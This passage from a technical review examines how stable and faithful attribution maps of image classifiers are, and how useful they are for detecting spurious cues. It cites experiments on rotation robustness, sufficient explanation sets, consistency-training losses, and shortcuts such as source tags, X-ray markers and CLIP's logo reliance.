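All these studies generate images from a network's invariances and then test people, because nobody can run the same search on a brain. Kamao and colleagues come closer to measuring human metamers directly. They altered a photograph in steps, along directions defined by a network's features, and used each participant's answers to find the point where the change became noticeable. Participants were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones, which suggests that the network matches human vision less well in early processing. Feather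 and colleagues found the clearest mismatch in late layers, but their participants had to name the object, while Kamao and colleagues' participants had to notice any difference.

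## Attribution maps when the input is transformed

Attribution maps are meant to show which parts of a particular photograph a network relies on, and whether it still relies on them after the object has moved. Synthesised images don't show this, although they can reveal what a network ignores. The simplest test is to transform a photograph, compute a second attribution map and compare it with the first.

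### How much maps change

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, ran this test on eight attribution methods. They drew 500 photographs from ImageNet and kept those the network labelled correctly, which left 391 for their main network, a ResNet-50. They changed the brightness, hue or saturation of each photograph, which should leave the map unchanged. They also rotated, rescaled and shifted the photographs, which should make the map move with the object.

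Tětková and Hansen kept the changes mild by setting each range so that the probability of the correct label fell by about 10% at one end. For ResNet-50, this allowed rotations up to 18 degrees, shifts up to 6% of the image and rescaling up to 11%. They compared the maps only in the area visible in both versions of the photograph.

For each method they averaged the correlation between the two maps over the whole range of a transformation. They averaged the probability of the right label in the same way, after raising both curves to start at 1, and divided:

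S = average correlation of the maps / average probability of the label.

If the correlation averages 0.76 and the probability averages 0.95, S is 0.8. A value below 1 means the map changed more than the output did, at least on these two scales. The table gives S for three of the six transformations.

| Method | Brightness | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.127 | 0.246 |
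| Input times gradient | 0.330 | 0.126 | 0.245 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.327 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 0.434 | 0.449 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.005 | 0.819 | 0.875 |
| LRP, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.632 | 0.480 | 0.532 |
| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.662 | 0.691 | 0.706 |
| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.923 | 0.796 | 0.792 |

Deconvolution and Guided Backprop are variants of the gradient that discard negative signals as they pass back through the network. The three versions of LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) use different rules to redistribute the output score. Two other convolutional networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetV2, showed similar tendencies.

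Every row describes the same network and photographs, so the spread from 0.126 to 0.819 under rotation must come from the methods. The value 1 has no special meaning, because a drop of 0.1 in a correlation isn't equivalent to a drop of 0.1 in a probability. The scores are more useful for comparing methods than for deciding whether a map is stable enough.

Even a perfectly invariant network would fail some of these comparisons. Brightening a photograph changes its pixel values, so input times gradient changes even if the gradient stays the same. We should therefore expect input times gradient to do worse than the gradient under changes of brightness. It did, scoring 0.330 against the gradient's 0.468, while the two methods differed by no more than about 0.01 on the other five transformations.

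Smoothness may explain part of LRP's success. Suppose a map has a single peak, 0 0 4 0 0 0, and after a rotation the peak lands one pixel away from where it should be, 0 0 0 4 0 0. The correlation between the two maps is −0.2. If we blur them to 0 1 2 1 0 0 and 0 0 1 2 1 0, the correlation rises to 0.4, although the error in position is the same. The two LRP versions with "Flat" in their names spread the relevance of each first-layer unit evenly over the pixels it covers, which blurs the map. They scored 0.796 and 0.691 under rotation, while the version without this step scored 0.480. The versions also differ in other rules, so blurring may not be the only cause.

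Tětková and Hansen trained each architecture twice, once with a broad set of random augmentations and once with a limited set, and the stability of the maps was nearly the same. But the limited set still included random crops and mirror images, and cropping shifts and rescales the object. The accuracies of the two ResNet-50s were also almost equal, at 80.3% and 79.9%. The comparison shows that further augmentation doesn't stabilise the maps, but not how the maps would behave for a network trained without any augmentation.

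### Stable maps that say little about the network

Even a copy of the photograph would be a perfectly stable map, so Tětková and Hansen also used pixel flipping to check faithfulness. They turned pixels black, from the highest score down, until they had replaced 20% of the image, and recorded how quickly the probability of the label fell. It should fall quickly if the highest-scoring pixels are the ones that matter for the prediction.

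All three versions of LRP combined fairly high stability with good results on the pixel-flipping check. Guided Backprop, the most stable method under rotation, did poorly on it, as did Deconvolution. Tětková and Hansen cite an earlier analysis showing that these two methods partly reconstruct the input image and depend little on the network. Without the check, Guided Backprop's results would have looked like the best available evidence that ResNet-50 relies on the same features when an object turns.

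Such checks become less informative with newer architectures. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) compared 14 attribution methods on ten networks, most of them vision transformers. Hiding an important region often had little effect on these transformers' predictions, and a standard masking score, Faithfulness Correlation, was no better than noise wherever they could compute it. They also found that Grad-CAM gives a nearly uniform map for EfficientViT, because this network's type of attention doesn't produce the spatial feature map that Grad-CAM needs. A uniform map would pass any test of stability without showing which regions matter to the prediction.

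### Networks whose invariance we know

As a control, Crabbé and van der Schaar used networks that are invariant by design. They shifted electrocardiograms and pictures of clothing with wrap-around, and reordered the atoms of molecules, the points of three-dimensional shapes and the words of film reviews. Reordering the words can ruin a review, but the input to the review network records only which words occur, so the output can't depend on their order.

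Gradient SHAP and feature permutation were not equivariant. The theory predicts this failure because both methods use random baselines, which the transformation changes. In one example, the network gave exactly the same probability of "T-shirt" before and after a shift, but Gradient SHAP produced visibly different maps.

Crabbé and van der Schaar then weakened the invariance by replacing the global pooling in their convolutional networks with a flattened layer. They trained one copy on randomly shifted data. Its output was almost invariant, but its attribution maps were much less equivariant than those of the original design. The image classifier whose gradient lost its equivariance during training was similar. Its design favours invariance to rotations and reflections, but training can weaken that invariance.

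The ResNet-50 that Tětková and Hansen tested is at best approximately invariant. As the function with the tiny ripple showed, a gradient can vary greatly while the output hardly changes, so the gradient's score of 0.127 under rotation is compatible with a network that recognises the object in much the same way at every angle.

The same result weakens an argument that Wróbel and colleagues give for their averaged maps. They reason that because predictions barely change under small transformations, anything in a map that doesn't move with the image must be an artefact of the architecture. The grid patterns probably are artefacts, but for a nearly invariant network, stable predictions don't guarantee that whatever stays fixed is an artefact.

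### Several sufficient sets of evidence

A map can also change abruptly when neither the method nor the network is at fault. Suppose a network's score for "cow" is the larger of two numbers, one from a head detector and one from a hide detector. In the original photograph, the detectors give 0.90 and 0.85. A small rotation makes the head slightly less clear and the hide slightly clearer, so they give 0.85 and 0.90. The score is still 0.90, but the gradient map shifts entirely from the head to the hide, because only the larger number affects the score.

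Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, developed a way to find such alternatives. They divide a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and look for a minimal sufficient explanation, a set of patches N with

f(N) ≥ 0.9 f(x),

where f(x) is the network's confidence in its label for the whole photograph, and f(N) is its confidence when it sees only the patches in N, with the rest blurred or blacked out. The set is minimal if no smaller part of it also reaches 90%. In the cow example, the head and the hide are each sufficient before and after the turn, since 0.85 is 94% of 0.90.

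There are too many combinations of 49 patches to try them all, so Shitole and colleagues use a beam search. It starts with several promising patches, adds one patch at a time to each, and keeps only the best sets at every step. They applied it to VGG, a convolutional classifier, and the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer (at most about a fifth of the image) were sufficient. When Grad-CAM chose the regions, ten patches were enough for only about half.

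The number of photographs with more than one sufficient set is less certain, because two reported figures appear to conflict. With their widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sets per photograph that share no patches. They also report that 79% of photographs have only one such set and 18% have two to four, which would put the average near 1.2. Either way, a substantial minority of photographs contain at least two separate regions that are each enough for the network. If sets may overlap by one patch, the proportion of photographs with several sets rises to at least 31%.

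The number also depends on the network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran the search for 13 networks on 5,000 photographs and allowed the sets to overlap. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still gave at least half the original confidence.

| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets with at least half the confidence |
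|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang, Khorram and Li call the ResNets disjunctive because these networks can be confident from any of several small sets of patches, as in the example with the head and the hide, but lose confidence quickly when part of a set is missing. The ordinary transformers are more compositional because they build up confidence from many patches together and lose it gradually. The choice between convolution and attention affected this behaviour less than how the network rescales its activity between layers. Batch normalization, which rescales with statistics from many images, made networks more disjunctive than layer or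 group normalization, which use one image at a time. Maps might therefore jump more often in networks with batch normalization. Measuring map stability in both kinds of network would test this.

### Finding out why a map changed

The search for sufficient sets suggests a way to interpret an unstable map. Suppose a map highlights the cow's head in the original photograph and its hide in the rotated one. We can blur everything except the head in the rotated photograph. If the network remains almost as confident as before, the head is still sufficient. If its confidence drops sharply, the network can no longer recognise the cow from the head alone, so the evidence it relies on has changed.

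The hide needs the same test. If the network can recognise the cow from the hide alone in both photographs, the map has switched between two sets of evidence that were available in both. If it can't in either, the hide may still contribute together with other regions, so we would also have to cover it and see whether the output changes. A map that highlights the hide is misleading if the network can't recognise the cow from the hide alone and covering the hide makes no difference.

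The position of the grid can interfere with these tests. On an image 224 pixels wide, each of the 7 by 7 patches is 32 pixels wide, and a shift of 16 pixels can split a head that had fitted into one patch. The network may then seem to need two patches instead of one. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) runs the same search on superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Superpixels follow the outlines in the image more closely than a fixed grid does, but segmenting the shifted image again may still produce different superpixels. It is safer to segment the original image and shift the segments with it.

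Comparing a single set from each photograph would also be a mistake. The search tool in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) returns the first sufficient set it finds among the pixels with the highest scores. If two sets are nearly tied, a slight rotation can change which one the tool returns. The paper also warns that the network's confidence in a sufficient set can be very low, because a set only has to keep the label the same to count as sufficient.

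One remedy is to look for sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary for the network's classification, as *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) does. In the cow example, neither the head nor the hide is necessary, because the network can use the other. Only the two together meet both conditions, before and after the turn. Comparing these larger sets would correctly show that nothing important had changed.

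### Training for consistent Grad-CAM maps

All these tests leave the network unchanged. Another approach is to train a network until its maps are consistent and test whether it also becomes more robust. If unstable maps reflect unstable evidence, and unstable evidence causes errors, then stabilising the evidence should prevent some errors.

An early example, *Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency* (2021), adds to the training loss a penalty equal to the squared difference between the Grad-CAM maps of an image and an altered copy. A network can bring this penalty to zero without using the same part of the object in both, by producing the same map for every image.

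Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, avoid this solution by also requiring the maps of different images to differ. Let e(x) be the Grad-CAM map of image x for its predicted label, and g a random combination of cropping, rescaling and mirroring. Their loss for x is

L = −log [ exp(s(g e(x), e(gx)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(g e(x), e(gⱼxⱼ)) / τ) ],

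where s is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant, which they set to 0.5. The sum runs over all the images in a batch, including x itself, each with its own random transformation. The loss is small when the transformed map of x resembles the map of the transformed x more than it resembles the maps of other images.

With batches of 32 images, the loss would be log 32, or about 3.47, if all the maps were identical. It would be about 1.65 if matching maps agreed perfectly and all others had nothing in common. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 3.15 on ImageNet's validation images, and one trained with the new loss scored 2.64, so the training did make its maps more consistent and more specific. The other results were:

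| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| Share of the Grad-CAM map inside the object's box | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| The same share with another explanation method | 74.8% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy on objects in unusual scenes | 40.7% | 38.3% |
| Share of the Grad-CAM map inside the box in unusual scenes | 51.7% | 74.2% |

When Pillai and colleagues used only the squared difference, without the comparison to other images, the share inside the box on ImageNet fell to 39.8%, well below the share with ordinary training. The maps spread over the whole image, as expected.

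The unusual scenes come from UnRel, a collection of photographs of scenes such as a person riding a giraffe. On these photographs, the Grad-CAM maps moved strongly onto the objects, but the network recognised the objects less often. Part of this drop may reflect the network's lower accuracy in general. Still, if the network had stopped relying on the surroundings, we would expect its recognition to improve when the surroundings are unusual.

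The third row of the table shows an improvement of less than one point under a second method, contrastive top-down attention, compared with 17 points under Grad-CAM. The second method already placed most of its map on the object before the training. Pillai and colleagues present this row as evidence that the improvement carries over, but it suggests that the training may have changed how the network's activity appears in Grad-CAM more than which parts of the image the network uses. A map that highlights the object also isn't always right. For the label "dogsled", the ordinary network's map highlighted the sled and the retrained network's map highlighted the dog.

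The loss did help in tasks where classes look alike. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 85.7% for aircraft types and from 80.1% to 81.5% for bird species. With only five or ten training photographs per bird species, the gain was 2 to 3.5 points. We can't tell from these gains whether the benefit came from consistent evidence or from an extra constraint that kept the network from overfitting.

### Training on evidence found by search

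*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that Grad-CAM is unreliable because a network can learn to produce consistent maps while the evidence it uses keeps changing. The paper replaces the map with a search that tests how the network responds when given only parts of the image.

The search divides a photograph into regions and adds them one by one to a black image. At each step it picks the region that most improves a score with three parts: the label's probability given the selected regions, the network's overall confidence, and how far the label's probability falls when those regions are removed from the photograph. It stops when the selected regions alone give the label a probability of 0.7. The result is an ordered list of regions, such as the cow's head, then its shoulder.

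Jiao and colleagues then transform the photograph and move the listed regions with it. At each step of the list, the loss penalises every other region r that scores too close to the listed region r*:

max(0, q(r) − q(r*) + δ),

where q is the search score after adding the region and δ is a safety margin. Suppose that δ is 0.1 and the cow's head scores 1.5 in the rotated photograph. A patch of grass that scores 1.6 adds 0.2 to the sum of penalties, and one that scores 1.3 adds nothing. A second term penalises the network if the complete list no longer gives the label a probability of 0.7. To avoid reinforcing bad evidence, they use only photographs that the network labels correctly and confidently and for which the search found a small region.

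They fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and measured stability on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 points. On the larger ViT-L/16, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23. The two earlier Grad-CAM losses from Pillai's group, adapted to transformers, left stability at 0.13 to 0.15.

The doubling is less impressive than it looks, because the stability score penalizes large regions. Jiao and colleagues compare the regions found for a photograph and for its mirror image. After undoing the reflection, they divide the area the regions share by the total area the regions cover. If that total is more than two thirds of the image, they multiply the result by the share of the image left uncovered. The selected regions covered 55% of the image on average before the fine-tuning, and 31% afterwards in the main comparison.

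Two regions that each cover 55% of the image and have an overlap of 0.5 cover 73% of it together, so they score only 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.13. Two regions of 31% cannot cover two thirds of the image together, so the penalty does not apply and an overlap of only 0.27 gives a score of 0.27. The average score could therefore double even if the evidence became less consistent. In seven variants of the method, stability mostly fell as the selected area grew, although one variant reached 0.25 with regions covering 55%. Smaller regions therefore probably explain only part of the increase.

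The improvement was again clearest with the method used for training. The search found regions that overlapped the object in 89% of photographs for the fine-tuned ViT-B/16, up from 82%. With a gradient-based method, the figure stayed at about 86% for ViT-B/16 but rose from 49% to 56% for ViT-L/16, so some of the benefit carried over.

### How much robustness followed

Jiao and colleagues measured how accurately two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the more recent ConvNeXt-B, label transformed photographs. All figures are percentages of ImageNet photographs labelled correctly.

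| Test images | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | ConvNeXt-B before | ConvNeXt-B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.34 | 80.22 | 83.75 | 83.45 |
| Cropped off-centre | 72.58 | 72.61 | 78.07 | 77.94 |
| Rotated by 15 to 45 degrees | 67.65 | 68.34 | 75.38 | 75.22 |
| Warped | 77.82 | 78.45 | 80.04 | 80.83 |
| Shrunk | 75.82 | 76.67 | 78.89 | 79.71 |

On average, the training raised accuracy on the transformed photographs by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for ConvNeXt-B. The transformations had lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.9 points, so the training recovered about 8% of the loss. It recovered about 6% for ConvNeXt-B, whose accuracy on cropped and rotated photographs fell slightly. Some of the loss can't be recovered, because a crop can cut off the object and shrinking removes detail.

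Even these small gains may not come from consistent evidence. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in the ordinary way, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.44% to 82.15%, more than half of the 1.14 points that their full method gained. The comparison for the two convolutional networks has no such control, and it gives one result per network without the variation between training runs, which matters when the differences are a few tenths of a point.

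On ViT-B/16, the Grad-CAM losses raised ImageNet accuracy to 82.5%, almost matching the search-based method's 82.6%, although they hadn't made the evidence more stable by the search-based measure. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and rooms, they reached 38.8% and 39.1%, compared with 36.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 40.9% for the search-based method. So they achieved more than half of the search-based method's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning without raising measured stability. The 1.8-point gap between the search-based method and the better Grad-CAM loss is the best sign in these results that consistent evidence helps.

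Consistent evidence may still be important for robustness, despite the small gains. A stability of 0.27 is low, and a network with a stability near 1 might behave differently. Jiao and colleagues measured stability on transformers but accuracy under geometric changes on convolutional networks, so we don't know how much stability the networks in the table gained. However, the results don't support using map stability as a substitute for testing the answers. If the convolutional networks responded to the training as the transformers did, their stability doubled while their robustness improved only slightly.

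One likely reason is that many errors arise after the network has located the object. In an example from Jiao and colleagues, the original network mistook a rotated milk can for a cocktail shaker even though its map stayed on the can. A more stable map couldn't have corrected this error, because the network had misread the can's features. To find out how common such errors are, we could sort the transformed photographs by whether the map stayed on the object, then compare the error rates of the two groups.

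## Attribution maps as detectors of reliance on the surroundings

An attribution map can be useful even if it changes when the image is rotated. If it highlights the grass in even one photograph of a cow, the network may be relying on the background, and researchers can check whether it is. Several research groups have found spurious cues this way, and controlled experiments have since tested how reliable such hints are.

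### Tags on horses and letters on X-rays

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its answers from its questioners' involuntary movements. The researchers compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes an image's local features statistically. Both recognized horses accurately.

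The layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) map for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider, while the map for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was typical of them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the deep network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The evidence that this classifier relied on the tag comes from the edits, but without the map the researchers might not have known what to edit.

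The deep network had also learned a shortcut, which was to treat blue padding at the edges of an image as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. They found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the maps to a common size, groups similar ones and presents the groups to a person. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

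In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Like the developers of several published detectors, they took positive images from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

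The maps averaged integrated gradients over many baselines, which were COVID-negative X-rays from the training set. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The swap lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63 and raised the negative image's by 13.85, an increase that multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to their p-values, no random patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the letters did, and only about four raised the negative image's score as much.

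The shoulders also tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners raised the log odds by 6.57. The map highlighted the shoulders only after the move, so the map of the original image did not show that their height mattered.

These edits show that the networks can respond strongly to the cues, but not how many diagnoses depend on them. Testing at a new hospital isn't enough to rule out this reliance. In the study, networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a detector could use it and still perform well.

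We can't estimate from case reports how often maps show the cues that matter, because when a map misses a cue, there is usually nothing to report. Measuring that requires experiments in which the researchers know what the network relies on.

### Shortcuts in a representation

For many systems, developers train a small classifier for each new task on the representations of a general-purpose encoder. A shortcut in the encoder could then affect every classifier built on it. An ordinary attribution map explains one output, such as the score for "horse". In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for encoder shortcuts with BiLRP, which instead explains why an encoder represents two images as similar.

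They measure the similarity of images x and x′ by multiplying their representations unit by unit and adding the products, Σₖ Φₖ(x)Φₖ(x′). BiLRP divides this number among pairs of input features, one from each image:

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′)).

For each unit k, ordinary LRP gives one map for x and another for x′. The operator ⊗ multiplies every score in the first map by every score in the second.

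Suppose an encoder has two units. The first outputs 3 when an X-ray contains printed text, and the second outputs 1 when it shows a shadow on the lung. Two X-rays that both contain text and a shadow have the representation (3, 1), so their dot-product similarity is 9 + 1 = 10. BiLRP assigns 9 to the pair of texts and 1 to the pair of shadows. The two patients are in fact alike, but nine tenths of the similarity comes from the printed text.

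Kauffmann and colleagues found something like this in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. They combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from an online collection, 342 of which showed the disease. A linear classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It made no mistakes on the NIH test images but misclassified 40% of the negative images from the online collection as COVID-19, though this percentage is imprecise because it represents about 10 of 25 images.

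BiLRP linked the text on one COVID-positive X-ray to the text on another. LRP maps of the classifier showed that it also used marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. These marks differed between the two collections, which could explain why the classifier recognized the NIH negatives but not the others. The researchers did not test this by editing the text on the X-rays, though, and other differences between the collections may have contributed.

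They did run such a test with photographs of trucks. BiLRP showed that the original CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained on images without captions, matched them by the trucks themselves. If the maps were right, adding the logo to every photograph should mislead a classifier built on CLIP but not one built on SimCLR or Barlow Twins. The classifiers had to distinguish eight kinds of truck, with 50 test photographs of each.

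| Encoder | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy with the logo added |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without five text-sensitive feature maps | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Both the results and the kind of error matched the prediction. Of CLIP's mistakes on the altered photographs, 55.1% were "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. For the second row, the researchers removed the five feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text, and the logo's effect almost disappeared. Removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2%, with or without the logo.

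The 4.5-point drop amounts to 18 of 400 photographs. CLIP relied on the logo, but it still recognized most trucks when the picture contained a misleading one. The maps correctly identified the logo as a cue, but only the test showed how much it affected CLIP's predictions.

A second prediction, about fish, has weaker support. BiLRP suggested that all three encoders matched some fish photographs by the people holding the fish. On a rebalanced set of photographs with people in them, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR. But SimCLR's accuracy was about the same on photographs without people, at 78.4%, so its drop doesn't show that the presence of people caused the errors. This test is also less controlled than adding a logo to an image, because choosing a subset of photographs changes more than one thing.

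Kauffmann and colleagues also showed that a map of locations can fail to reveal the problem. They studied a simple system that detects faulty products by comparing their pixels with those of the most similar fault-free examples. The map mostly highlighted the real defects. But when they split it by level of detail, they found that part of the score came from very fine texture, much of it irrelevant. They predicted that a smoother method of resizing the images, which removes such texture, would harm the system, and the share of missed defects did rise from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images first prevented most of the damage.

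### Explanations in new environments

An attribution map has to work in a new environment to warn us about it. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* using Terra Incognita, the camera-trap photographs on which classifiers lose accuracy at new locations. They trained networks on photographs from three locations and tested them on photographs from a fourth. There, Grad-CAM often highlighted tree branches and other background, even when the network classified the animal correctly.

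The test of the maps' fidelity starts with a blurred photograph and restores its pixels in order of their scores, highest first. Fidelity is the area under the curve of the network's output for the right label, scaled so that the output for the full photograph is 1. It is high if a few top-scoring pixels are enough to restore the output. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM) and GroupDRO, which trains for the environment where the network currently does worst.

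| Training method | Fidelity at training locations | Fidelity at new locations | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.778 | 0.584 | 24.9% |
| GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 | 19.5% |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 | 15.0% |

Fidelity fell at new locations for all three training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that the two specialized methods, GroupDRO and IRM, did worse than ordinary training, but their figures are more mixed. GroupDRO had the highest fidelity at new locations. IRM had the smallest drop, but only because its maps were already much less faithful at the training locations.

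The score depends on the network as well as the map, so a network that needs to see most of a photograph to recognize anything will score low even with a perfect map. Still, the drop suggests that Grad-CAM becomes a less reliable guide to the network's evidence where we most need one.

Li and colleagues then trained networks to give consistent explanations across environments. Nobody has a photograph of the same coyote in the same pose at two camera traps, so they blend photographs of different animals of one species. If x comes from one location, x′ from another, and e is the explanation method, they penalize the difference between

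e(τx + (1 − τ)x′) and τe(x) + (1 − τ)e(x′),

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. For example, a blend with 80% of one coyote photograph should have a map that is 80% of that photograph's map and 20% of the other's. A further penalty on the total size of the scores discourages maps that spread evenly over everything.

Average accuracy at new locations rose from 46.1% with ordinary training to 53.0%. This gain is much larger than those from the previous section's consistency losses, and larger than IRM's. It was 14.3 points at one location, 6 to 7 at two others and only 0.2 at the fourth. Li and colleagues took the accuracy figures for ordinary training and IRM from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study instead of rerunning those methods, so some of the difference could come from the setup.

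It is also unclear whether consistent evidence caused the gain. A linear network has the same gradient w for every image, so the gradient of a blend and the blend of the two gradients both equal w. The network therefore satisfies the constraint exactly, even if it relies entirely on grass. With gradient maps, the constraint rewards networks that behave linearly between environments, whatever cue they use. Grad-CAM, which Li and colleagues used for the photographs, is more complicated, but nothing in the loss refers to the animal.

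In their tests of the separate parts of the loss, on another set of photographs, more consistent maps didn't always come with higher accuracy. Ordinary training reached 74.6% accuracy and the full method 80.2%. The penalty on the size of the scores alone reduced the maps' inconsistency by 64% but lowered accuracy to 71.2%. The consistency penalty alone reduced inconsistency by just 9% but raised accuracy to 78.1%. The full method reduced inconsistency by 23% in this comparison but by about 80% in the main results for the same environment, so these percentages are uncertain.

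### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A detector should respond differently to a network that uses a cue than to one that doesn't. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimal test of this. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned can't be evidence about what it learned. Guided Backprop, the most stable method under rotation in Tětková and Hansen's experiment, failed this check. Li and colleagues report that only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, of the methods tested.

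This test is easy to pass, because a trained network differs from a random one in almost every respect. Users usually want to distinguish two trained networks, one of which relies on a spurious cue. *Feature salience* made this comparison with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. Some networks trained with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, others with the watermark on half of each, and others with no watermark. The table gives each kind of network's AUC for separating dogs from cats, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

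| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first network used the watermark as a sign of a dog, since its AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when the watermark was no longer linked to dogs. The second network's performance hardly changed. A good detector would therefore highlight the watermark much more for the first network than for the second.

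None of the five attribution methods detected whether a network relied on the watermark. In watermarked photographs, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average score per pixel, however the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in these scores, while whether the network had learned it as a cue or as noise accounted for only 2 to 3%. The scores were highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. A simple edge filter, which uses no information from the network, produced similar maps.

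The methods included LRP with the same settings that had revealed the tag on the horse photographs, so a highlighted tag alone would have been poor evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues had better reasons to believe the map, because their edits changed the answer and the deep network's map for the same photograph didn't highlight the tag.

The brightness of the watermark helps explain its high scores. When the researchers reversed the encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, the networks performed just as well as before. But for Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the scores in its area instead of raising them. Kindermans and colleagues had found a similar dependence on encoding in their experiment with digits.

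The experiment has limits. Watermarks also affected the output of networks trained without them, whose AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half of the photographs had one, so highlighting the watermark was not entirely wrong for these networks. The study also discarded the signs of the scores. A signed map might have shown that the watermark counted towards "dog" in the first network and towards neither animal in the second. The result is still discouraging for maps without signs, which people often use.

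An example with audio was more encouraging. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings of emotional speech as a spurious cue. For one recording with a cough, the map of a network trained on the altered data marked the cough as the most important part, while the map of a network trained on the original data marked the word "great" and gave the cough only some importance. Over all the recordings, the explanation located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. The comparison between the two networks is more informative than the AUC, because a map that highlighted every loud noise might also locate coughs well.

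### Cues that a map can miss

A network can rely on the absence of a cue. If it has learned that photographs of horses carry a source tag, a missing tag counts against "horse". When the corner where the tag would appear is black, a plain gradient map can show this reliance, but integrated gradients with a black baseline can't, because it scores every black pixel zero.

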